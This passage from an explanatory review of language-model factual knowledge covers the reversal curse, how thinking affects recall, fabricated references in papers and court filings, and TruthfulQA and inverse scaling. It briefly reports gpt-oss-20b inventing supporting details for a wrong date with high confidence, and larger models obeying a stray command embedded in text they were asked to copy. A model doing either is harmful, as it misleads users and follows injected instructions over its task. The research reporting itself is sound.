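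GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 parent-child pairs to test in reverse. When asked for the parent's child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each. That 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%, because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named. However, its training text is unknown, and few documents mention a celebrity's mother without first mentioning the celebrity.

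*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always make a fair test. For example, the question of which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival has no single answer, because many films premiere there. WikiProfile therefore adds the director's name to the question. WikiProfile's reversal gap is also much smaller than the one in the experiments with invented facts. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Web text often states a well-known fact in both directions, which may explain much of why the gap is smaller.

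Models often recognize the answer to a reversed question even when they can't produce it. When WikiProfile questions came with four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that only recall fails.

An experiment by Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, supports a different explanation. They trained Llama 2 13B on invented facts of the form "name is description" and then asked for the name. Its answers scored only 2 out of 100 for word overlap with the right name, but when given four options, it picked the right one 70% of the time. For facts of the form "description is name", the model scored 91 when it had to produce the name but picked the right option only 28% of the time,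 barely better than chance.

If the model had stored a two-way link, the options should have helped in both cases. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model starts from each name in the options and tries to recall the matching description, which works only if training taught it to go from name to description. When they asked models to write a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name. Recognition may therefore need only the forward association, so the models in WikiProfile may not have stored the reverse one.

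Work on fixing the reversal curse also suggests that models store the two directions of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. These methods produced correct reversals only if the hidden parts sometimes included the name that the reverse question would ask for. If that name was never hidden, accuracy dropped to 0% on all three sets of facts where this check was possible.

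Even in models that had learned to reverse facts, the internal state for a fact stayed far from the state for its reverse. A simple classifier couldn't distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. The models seem to have stored a fact and its reverse separately, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. Some of WikiProfile's recall failures on reverse questions may therefore be failures to store the fact in one direction.

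### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between the most-viewed and least-viewed articles from 21 points to 12.5. In models whose training included thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they hadn't encoded. These figures count only gains, and Calderon and colleagues note that thinking also made some known facts unavailable.

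More varied guessing doesn't explain the gains. It could raise the chance of at least one right answer in eight tries but not make a model right nearly every time, and models trained to think became more consistent. With step-by-step prompting, which Calderon and colleagues used for the Gemma models, the three larger Gemmas were more likely to produce a right answer at least once but less likely to repeat it reliably. The benefit may therefore depend on training and not just on extra text.

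Thinking can help a model answer questions that need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two possible reasons with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that extra tokens give the model more computation, regardless of their content. To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length of the filler mattered.

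Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, which suggests that computation alone accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, though, filler never fully matched ordinary thinking. On SimpleQA, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, but results declined from about 4,000.

The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. While thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from reasoning like this, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. This effect may also explain why thinking narrows the reversal gap, since a model can list candidate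 bands and recall the members of each.

False facts in the thinking text can lead to wrong answers. On SimpleQA, 41% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, and 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions exaggerate this difference because they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The effect was smaller but still noticeable when attempts at the same question were compared.

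In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) report much less benefit from thinking. They varied its length in 14 models on three sets of knowledge questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. The share for gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

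In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details and expressed fairly high confidence in that year, which was wrong. Longer thinking doesn't always make models more likely to answer. With longer thinking, Grok-3 mini's error share on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions, not correct answers.

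These results conflict less than they seem to, because Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared short thinking with long. Zhao and colleagues agree that turning thinking on can help, but find that the benefit levels off as thinking gets longer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing further at 2,048.

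The studies also score errors differently. Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured whether at least one of up to 100 answers was right, so wrong answers didn't lower the score and lucky guesses counted. Calderon and colleagues left abstentions out of their grades. If a model starts answering wrongly where it used to abstain, only the error share used by Zhao and colleagues fully reflects the added errors.

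Zhao and colleagues also state formally that thinking can't supply a fact the parameters lack, which fits the low recovery rate for unencoded facts. A moderate amount of thinking seems worthwhile for simple factual questions, but much more is likely to add cost and perhaps errors.

### Wikipedia facts and obscure researchers

A model can encode 98% of a set of Wikipedia facts and still know little about the less prominent computer scientists in Li's test, because the two tests sample very different facts. Developers tend to favor Wikipedia in training data, and other websites copy and discuss it. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, and used Google Search to discard those whose questions were ambiguous. Even the least-viewed articles they used are about subjects that someone considered worth an encyclopedia entry, while a researcher's co-author or lesser-known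 system may appear on only a few pages.

Even a fairly small model has the capacity, in principle, to store the whole English Wikipedia, so it is unsurprising that far larger models store nearly all of its opening paragraphs. The same reasoning does not extend to all the papers, people and places on the web.

Some failures on obscure researchers may still be recall failures, because Li's test never supplies the surrounding text. But thinking barely raised accuracy on questions about these researchers, and did not raise it at all on the rarest facts. If models had stored most of those facts, thinking should have recovered many more of them. The finding that recall is the bottleneck therefore seems sound for facts in Wikipedia's opening paragraphs, but we can infer little from it about facts that few documents mention.

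### Training and prompting for recall

Rewriting the training text is the best-supported way to make stored facts easier to recall. In the experiments with invented biographies, rewriting only some people's biographies also improved answers about the others. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li suggest using small models to rephrase important but rare material, since the rewriting model doesn't need to know the facts and even shuffling the sentences or translating them into French helps.

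They also recommend mixing questions and answers into the main training text instead of saving them for post-training. When they did this for half of the invented people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But repeating facts in several forms may use up capacity, so it is probably most useful in models with capacity to spare. In the 35-million-parameter models described earlier, adding questions and answers reduced recall from biographies.

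Researchers have proposed several remedies for reversal:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text both forward and backward while keeping names intact. This doubles the number of training tokens. Given the same computation, their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones.
- One of the methods that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested puts a copy of each sentence with parts hidden in front of the full sentence. With it, Gemma 3 4B correctly reversed 45% of facts about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training.
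- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and invented facts. The benefit for a large assistant could be much smaller if its training text already states many facts in both directions.

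Post-training can also teach a model to make better use of thinking. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on real Google search queries. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. Training probably helped so little there because a model of this size never stored most of the facts SimpleQA tests. The model's thinking became only slightly longer, from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and often reached the right answer sooner.

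A developer can have a model generate several passages of thinking and prefer those whose facts are correct, without further training. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that this would raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, they checked the facts with web search, and a system with web search could often look up the answer directly. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward models for recalling true facts before answering.

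## Fabricated citations

A scholarly reference gives the authors, title, year, journal or conference, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a code unique to one publication. These details must all describe the same work, so a model that recalls a paper's title but not its authors will still get the reference wrong. The format is much easier to learn than the facts because millions of documents contain similar reference lists. Even a small model can therefore write a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Coding assistants invent software packages for much the same reason.

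### Which details go wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models to write references from memory on 50 computer science topics, and checked about 108,000 of them field by field. Author names were the least accurate field in every model and setting. The table shows the percentage of references in which two sizes of Qwen 2.5 got each field right when asked for five at a time.

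| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | Identifier | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 9.3 | 39.1 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 22.7 | 4.3 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16.0 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 39.8 | 54.9 | 10.5 |

The larger model got more than twice as many whole references right, but about nine in ten of its references still contained an error. If its errors in the five fields were independent, only 0.7% of its references would have been entirely right. The actual figure of 10.5% suggests that the model has learned the details of a few works well and only fragments of the others. Author lists are the main obstacle to an entirely correct reference, probably because most papers have several authors and any of the names can be wrong.

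The larger model got more identifiers right than titles, which is odd because a DOI is close to an arbitrary string. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model memorized an unusual number of DOIs. But their checker starts by looking up the identifier, so it may also have accepted identifiers that belong to other real papers.

Citation style made no significant difference. Across eight styles, the error rate for any field varied by less than four percentage points. But when the 32-billion-parameter model had to supply 15 references instead of five, the share that were entirely right fell from 10.5% to 8.0%. Across the models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate, and accuracy dropped sharply after that. Asking for fewer references is therefore an easy way to avoid some fabrications.

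### How the *Predictable Confabulations* test works

It takes more than two model sizes to show the shape of the relationship between size and accuracy. Smith and colleagues tested 38 models. Sixteen of these have a known size, between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and use all their parameters for every token. Each model had to list ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalog, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. The prompt told them to provide ten references and no commentary, which gave them little opportunity to abstain, so the test measures their knowledge much better than their caution.

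An automated service, SourceVerify, searched for each reference in catalogs such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar and compared the fields. The title and identifier each carry a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A matching field adds its weight, and a contradicted one subtracts it. The score is this total divided by the combined weight of the fields the reference includes, or zero if the total is negative. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. A language model, Kimi K2, then rated each work as relevant to the topic (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). The quality of the reference is the product of the two scores.

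Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four authors did the validation without Smith's ratings. People checked 288 references and agreed with the service on 94.4% of ratings. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained at least one mistake, and it never accepted a fabricated reference as real. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the service inflated the scores.

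### The formula

A curve fitted to the 16 models gives

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula reproduces the published scores only if P is in billions. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, the expression in brackets is 1.34 + 2.76 − 5.19 = −1.09, which gives a quality of 0.25.

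| Parameters | 1,000,000 works on the topic | 100 works on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.40 |

By this formula, a model needs about 44 billion parameters to reach a quality of 0.5 on the larger topic and about 770 billion on the smaller one. A tenfold increase in parameters raises quality as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. Frequency may still matter a lot for any single paper, because a larger literature mostly adds new papers to remember and only sometimes repeats the details of old ones. Some of the low scores on small topics may also reflect a shortage of suitable papers, since ten good references on rural dropout prevention would be almost a third of the works OpenAlex lists on that subject.

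Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions in its internal representations, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. If N directions are available, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, so quadrupling N halves it. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal, which grows with its frequency in the training text, is stronger than the interference. Larger models have less interference, so they can recall facts with weaker signals. The data fit this account, but they would fit others too, and the experiment can't test the account's assumptions separately.

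Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in quality and the number of works for another 18%. Much of the remaining 40% comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen 3 8B, with thinking off, averaged 0.05, although the formula predicts the same score for both. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and the later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. Within the Llama family, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.22, so the drop from 3.1 to 3.3 is equivalent to making the model roughly five times smaller.

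Thinking didn't reliably help either. It raised the score of Qwen 3 8B from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered the 14B version's score from 0.23 to 0.17 and the 32B version's from 0.29 to 0.21. The comparison is imperfect because the models always chose the most probable token when thinking was off but not when it was on. Still, these results give no reason to expect the gains that thinking brought on Wikipedia facts. A model can find the tenth king of Nepal by listing the kings in order, but it has no similar way to recall who wrote a paper it only partly remembers.

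### From templates to real papers

The smallest models fill in templates when they generate references. SourceVerify could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced. Eight of the model's nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen 3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in its references on all 24 topics.

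In the middle, models increasingly name real papers but get some details wrong. The shares below are for three Llama 3.1 models.

| Parameters | Fully verified | Partly confirmed or unclear | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

Every kind of faulty reference became rarer as models grew, but those with no detectable source declined fastest. Partly confirmed or unclear references made up 40% of the faulty references at 8 billion parameters and 54% at 405 billion. A larger model's faulty references may therefore be harder to spot, since a reader who searches for the title will often find a real paper.

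Larger models also recall papers that are less famous. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model and 589 for a version with additional training. Across ten models, the median fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in size. Rare facts in general follow the same pattern.

The gains shrink near the top. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81 for quality, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85. Smith and colleagues take this as a hint that the largest open models may still have room to improve. But DeepSeek leads because its references were more relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most accurate bibliographic details of all 38 models, at 0.92 against DeepSeek's 0.89, but lost more points for off-topic works. Its quality score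 of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean that 19% of its references were invented.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. According to the paper, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rural topic, while the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both estimates extend the curve to around 100 times the size of the largest model used to fit it, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. They may also be too low for current designs. DeepSeek is a mixture of experts, and such models tended to fall below the curve. The formula predicts that a model of DeepSeek's size would score 0.56 on the rural topic, compared with its actual 0.43. A small model with access to a catalog could look up the 32 works.

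The evidence for the formula is correlational. Developers' training text is private, so the number of works on a topic stands in for how often those works appeared in training. Larger models may also have been trained on better data. Every model received the same prompt, and all topics were in English, so the coefficients could change with another prompt or language. They could also change for facts other than references. The finding that larger models fabricate fewer references on a given topic is much more secure, because it holds within all four model families and agrees with the results for Qwen 2.5.

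### Fabricated references in scientific papers

If larger models fabricate less, one might expect fabricated references to be disappearing from the literature. In published papers the opposite has happened. The number that reach print depends on three things:

fabricated share = share of references taken from a model × share of those that are fabricated × share of fabrications that nobody catches

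The number of fabricated references in published papers can rise even as models improve, if authors rely on models for more of their references. Suppose authors take 0.5% of their references from a model that fabricates 40% of them, and catch half of the fabrications. Then 0.1% of published references are fabricated. If a better model fabricates only 20%, but authors take 3% of their references from it and still catch half of the fabrications, the share triples to 0.3%.

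Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Until late 2022, a fairly stable share of titles could not be found because of typing errors or gaps in the catalogs. The share then rose, and they count only the increase as fabricated. By August 2025 this increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

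These references are spread thinly over many papers. Most of the growth came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were untraceable, so a few wholly fake papers can't explain it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 79% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv pass moderation, and that 85% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

A separate audit in *The Lancet*, which Badalova and Mayr (2026) summarize in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The trend is the same as in the four archives, but the level is far lower. In each archive, including PubMed Central, the share of papers with an untraceable reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50. Much of the difference is probably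 because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with an identifier, which invented papers often lack. The count based on titles may also include some real but uncataloged works, so the exact level is uncertain, although the growth is well established.

Conferences in computing show the same growth on a smaller scale:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them were at the most recent one, EMNLP 2025.
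- The testing company GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, about 1% of the total. Each paper had gone through three to five reviewers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).
- At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, confirmed cases rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference from this field with a real title and venue in which every author was wrong, although all of them were prominent researchers. A search by title alone would miss it.

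Greater use of AI is the most likely reason for the growth. On arXiv, fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. Direct tests of models mostly show falling error rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. But it also cites a later study, on a different task, in which only 40–50% of GPT-4o's references existed. Rates from different tests don't form a reliable trend. Nobody has measured how many references authors take from models, so we can't calculate how much improvements in models have offset greater use.

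### Court filings

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on content invented by AI, usually a case that doesn't exist. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it contained 2,334, but the quarterly counts fell during 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that there were 462 decisions in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November.

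Use of AI was growing over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. Rising use and falling counts suggest that fewer fabrications per use now reach a judge. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully after three years of published sanctions, although most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves and may never have heard of the sanctions.

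The decline may be smaller than it looks. If the quarterly counts go by decision date, the database now has 944 decisions from before 2026, up from 712 at the end of 2025. Late additions will probably raise the counts for recent quarters too, and the drop from the first quarter to the third is only 86. The database also leaves out fabrications that no court noticed. Judges increasingly see false quotations and misstatements of law, which are harder to detect than an invented case. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit made this point in February 2026, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

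### Automated reference checking

Fabricated references are unusually easy to check, because catalogs list most real publications and a program can search them in seconds. But failing to find a work doesn't prove it was invented. Badalova and Mayr ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong authors or identifiers to works that nobody could trace.

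| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed one problem but flagged half of the valid references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. Many of these errors happened because programs misread references in PDF files, and others because the catalogs lacked the cited works.

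False alarms matter more in ordinary papers than in this test, where almost a third of the references had problems. If 4 references in 1,000 are fabricated, as on arXiv in 2025, a checker with RefChecker's error rates would catch nearly all 4 and wrongly flag about 500 others. Three documents are too few to estimate these rates reliably, and cleaner files would probably produce fewer false alarms. SourceVerify did much better on the references in *Predictable Confabulations*, but its input was plain text in one standard format. At present, editors can use a checker to choose which references to look up by hand, but its results don't justify rejecting a paper.

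Checking references before anyone sees them makes more sense. An assistant with access to a catalog could look up each reference as it writes and drop those it can't confirm. If the check raised a false alarm, the user would lose one usable reference instead of being accused of misconduct. A checker inside the assistant would also receive the title and authors as separate fields, which avoids errors from misread PDFs.

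Wrong details can also be detected from the model's internal state, without a catalog. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal state of Qwen 2.5 32B to detect errors in individual reference fields, such as authors, titles and years. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. The model therefore seems to have no general internal signal for invented details, and a detector has to learn each field separately. Suppressing a small set of neurons linked to these errors also made the references more accurate. The method requires access to the model's internals. It can't supply a name the model didn't store in training, so it is more useful for deciding when to abstain than for correcting references.

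Catalogs are becoming less reliable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. Their own method accepts a title if several papers cite it, so it would count a fabrication as real once enough authors had copied it. A checker that requires a publisher's record or the text of the paper avoids this mistake, but it will wrongly flag more obscure but genuine works. Confirming that a paper exists also doesn't show whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

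## Common misconceptions and dominant associations

Most of the errors described so far occur because a model has learned its training text incompletely, so larger models tend to make fewer of them. But some falsehoods are common in that text, and a model that predicts the text better could repeat them more often. Suppose 70% of the pages about a superstition present it as true. A model that predicted those pages perfectly would repeat the superstition 70% of the time, or every time if it always chose the most probable answer. A frequent association can also displace a rarer, correct one, even if every sentence in the training text is true, and better prediction could make this error more common too.

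### TruthfulQA and its control questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this idea with 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote a first batch of questions and discarded those that their main target, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. They graded the answers themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts.

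When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of truthful answers fell from 37% for the smallest model to 20% for the largest. Larger models also generally did worse in three other model families. A person with internet access answered 94% of the questions truthfully.

To test whether odd phrasing had caused the decline in truthfulness, Lin, Hilton and Evans changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly traced fortune cookies to China but correctly traced chocolate chip cookies to the United States. On these control questions, larger models were more truthful in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The larger models therefore had trouble with the misconceptions rather than the form of the questions.

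The headline result still needs careful interpretation, because small models often scored well by giving answers with almost no content. The table shows the GPT-3 results with the standard prompt. An "informative" answer helps to answer the question, whether or not it is true. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
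|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

A 500-fold increase in parameters made GPT-3 much more likely to give an informative answer, but at every size about one in five of those answers was truthful. The share of false answers rose mainly because uninformative answers disappeared. This is still a poor result, given how much the same increase helped on the control questions.

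Empty answers can't explain the whole decline. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where the score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten true and false answers. GPT-Neo/J scored about 12 points lower at 6 billion parameters than at 125 million. This suggests that some of the decline was a real shift toward popular falsehoods.

The choice of questions was also biased against the largest GPT-3 model, because the researchers had removed many that it could answer. On the 380 questions they hadn't tested on it, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 at 350 million parameters to 0.26 at 6.7 billion, then rose to 0.28 at 175 billion. So the selection may explain the drop between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters on the full set of questions, but not the earlier decline.

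Prompting had a larger effect than size. When the 175-billion-parameter model was prompted to avoid common myths and say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, its truthful answers rose from 20% to 58%. Answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so the prompt mostly replaced false answers with abstentions.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find more cases. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes but no higher ones, mainly because the entries didn't show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in practice. They measured size by training computation, which depends on both parameters and training data, so their trends don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

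They proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the prompt | 4 | Told to end a quotation with "heavy", a model still writes that absence makes the heart grow "fonder" |
| The model imitates flaws in its training text | 1 | A model rejects a valid argument that people also tend to get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, a model answers "dog" |
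| The prompt contains correct but misleading examples | 2 | Every good bet in the examples wins, so a model calls a bad bet wise because it happened to win |

Only one of the contest's 11 tasks involves imitation, and it tests logic rather than facts. The correct answer to every question in that task is "Yes", so a growing bias toward "No" would be enough to lower a model's accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. The contest therefore adds little to TruthfulQA's evidence on misconceptions. Its more lasting result concerns how performance changes with scale, since several of the trends soon reversed.

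*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results for Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, performance still fell on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved on one. A possible explanation, using the beagle question, is that a small model answers at random, a medium-sized one associates beagles with dogs but doesn't account for the "not", and a large enough one handles both. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four declining trends flat or U-shaped.

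The label "U-shaped" can overstate the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, large PaLM models still did worse than small ones. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the logic task, but on the altered quotations it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On another task, models got better with scale at copying text that contained a stray command, then got worse as they began to obey the command. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a different inverse trend, in which larger models start long answers with fewer errors but deteriorate faster.

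The contest results make it risky to assume that any trend on misconceptions will continue in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues found it hard to say whether imitation and memorized text would become less of a problem as models grow.

### What changed in later models

The best evidence on post-training comes from an appendix to *TruthfulQA*. Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the largest of these models, multiple-choice scores rose with size. Without that training, the scores of Anthropic's models fell with size, as GPT-3's did. The underlying models were the same, so the training must have reversed the trend.

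The largest models in two other families, OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher, also improved with size, but slowly. A straight line fitted to the InstructGPT results predicts that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, whereas a person scores 95%. Lin, Hilton and Evans expected faster progress than that and warned that three sizes per family are too few to support strong conclusions. Their calculation still suggests that increasing model size was an inefficient way to reduce these errors.

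Post-training doesn't always weaken a memorized pattern. One contest task asked models to copy a sentence exactly, including a typo. Inverse scaling was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which became more likely to correct the typo as their size increased.

Training data seems to matter too. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared TruthfulQA scores across 63 base models from 16 families. Scores tended to fall with size among small models and rise with size among larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in Meta's OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi, which Amin describes as families with curated training text, showed no decline at any size tested. Curation is a plausible reason, but Amin concedes that Qwen3 also differs from earlier Qwen models in other ways.

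The turning points are rough estimates. Falcon's is based on only three models, and the 95% interval for Pythia runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. The OLMo models scored 31.1% at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The safer conclusion is that larger base models don't always do worse on misconceptions, and that the training recipe can matter as much as size.

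Amin also tried to make small models more truthful by adding a fixed "truth direction" to their internal state. According to the abstract, this corrected 60% of misaligned outputs in a model of 410 million parameters, but the results show only that 60% of outputs changed. In one example, the adjusted model is given a logic puzzle about whether penguins can fly and completes it by calling the Antarctic a paradise for penguins.

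The stage of training matters as well as its content. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives models a prompt containing obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tests them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that has learned to recognize what sounds true will do badly on this test. During training, models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility. A difference in performance between two model sizes could therefore partly depend on when their developers stopped training.

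Another problem is that TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have learned these answers without becoming less prone to other myths. *DISCO* (2025) describes a revised version with 791 questions, in which the TruthfulQA researchers removed outdated items and recommended having the model choose between one true and one false answer. The revision keeps most of the old questions, so it doesn't solve this problem. Questions about new misconceptions, with matched control questions, would test current assistants much better than TruthfulQA does.

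### Knowledge overshadowing

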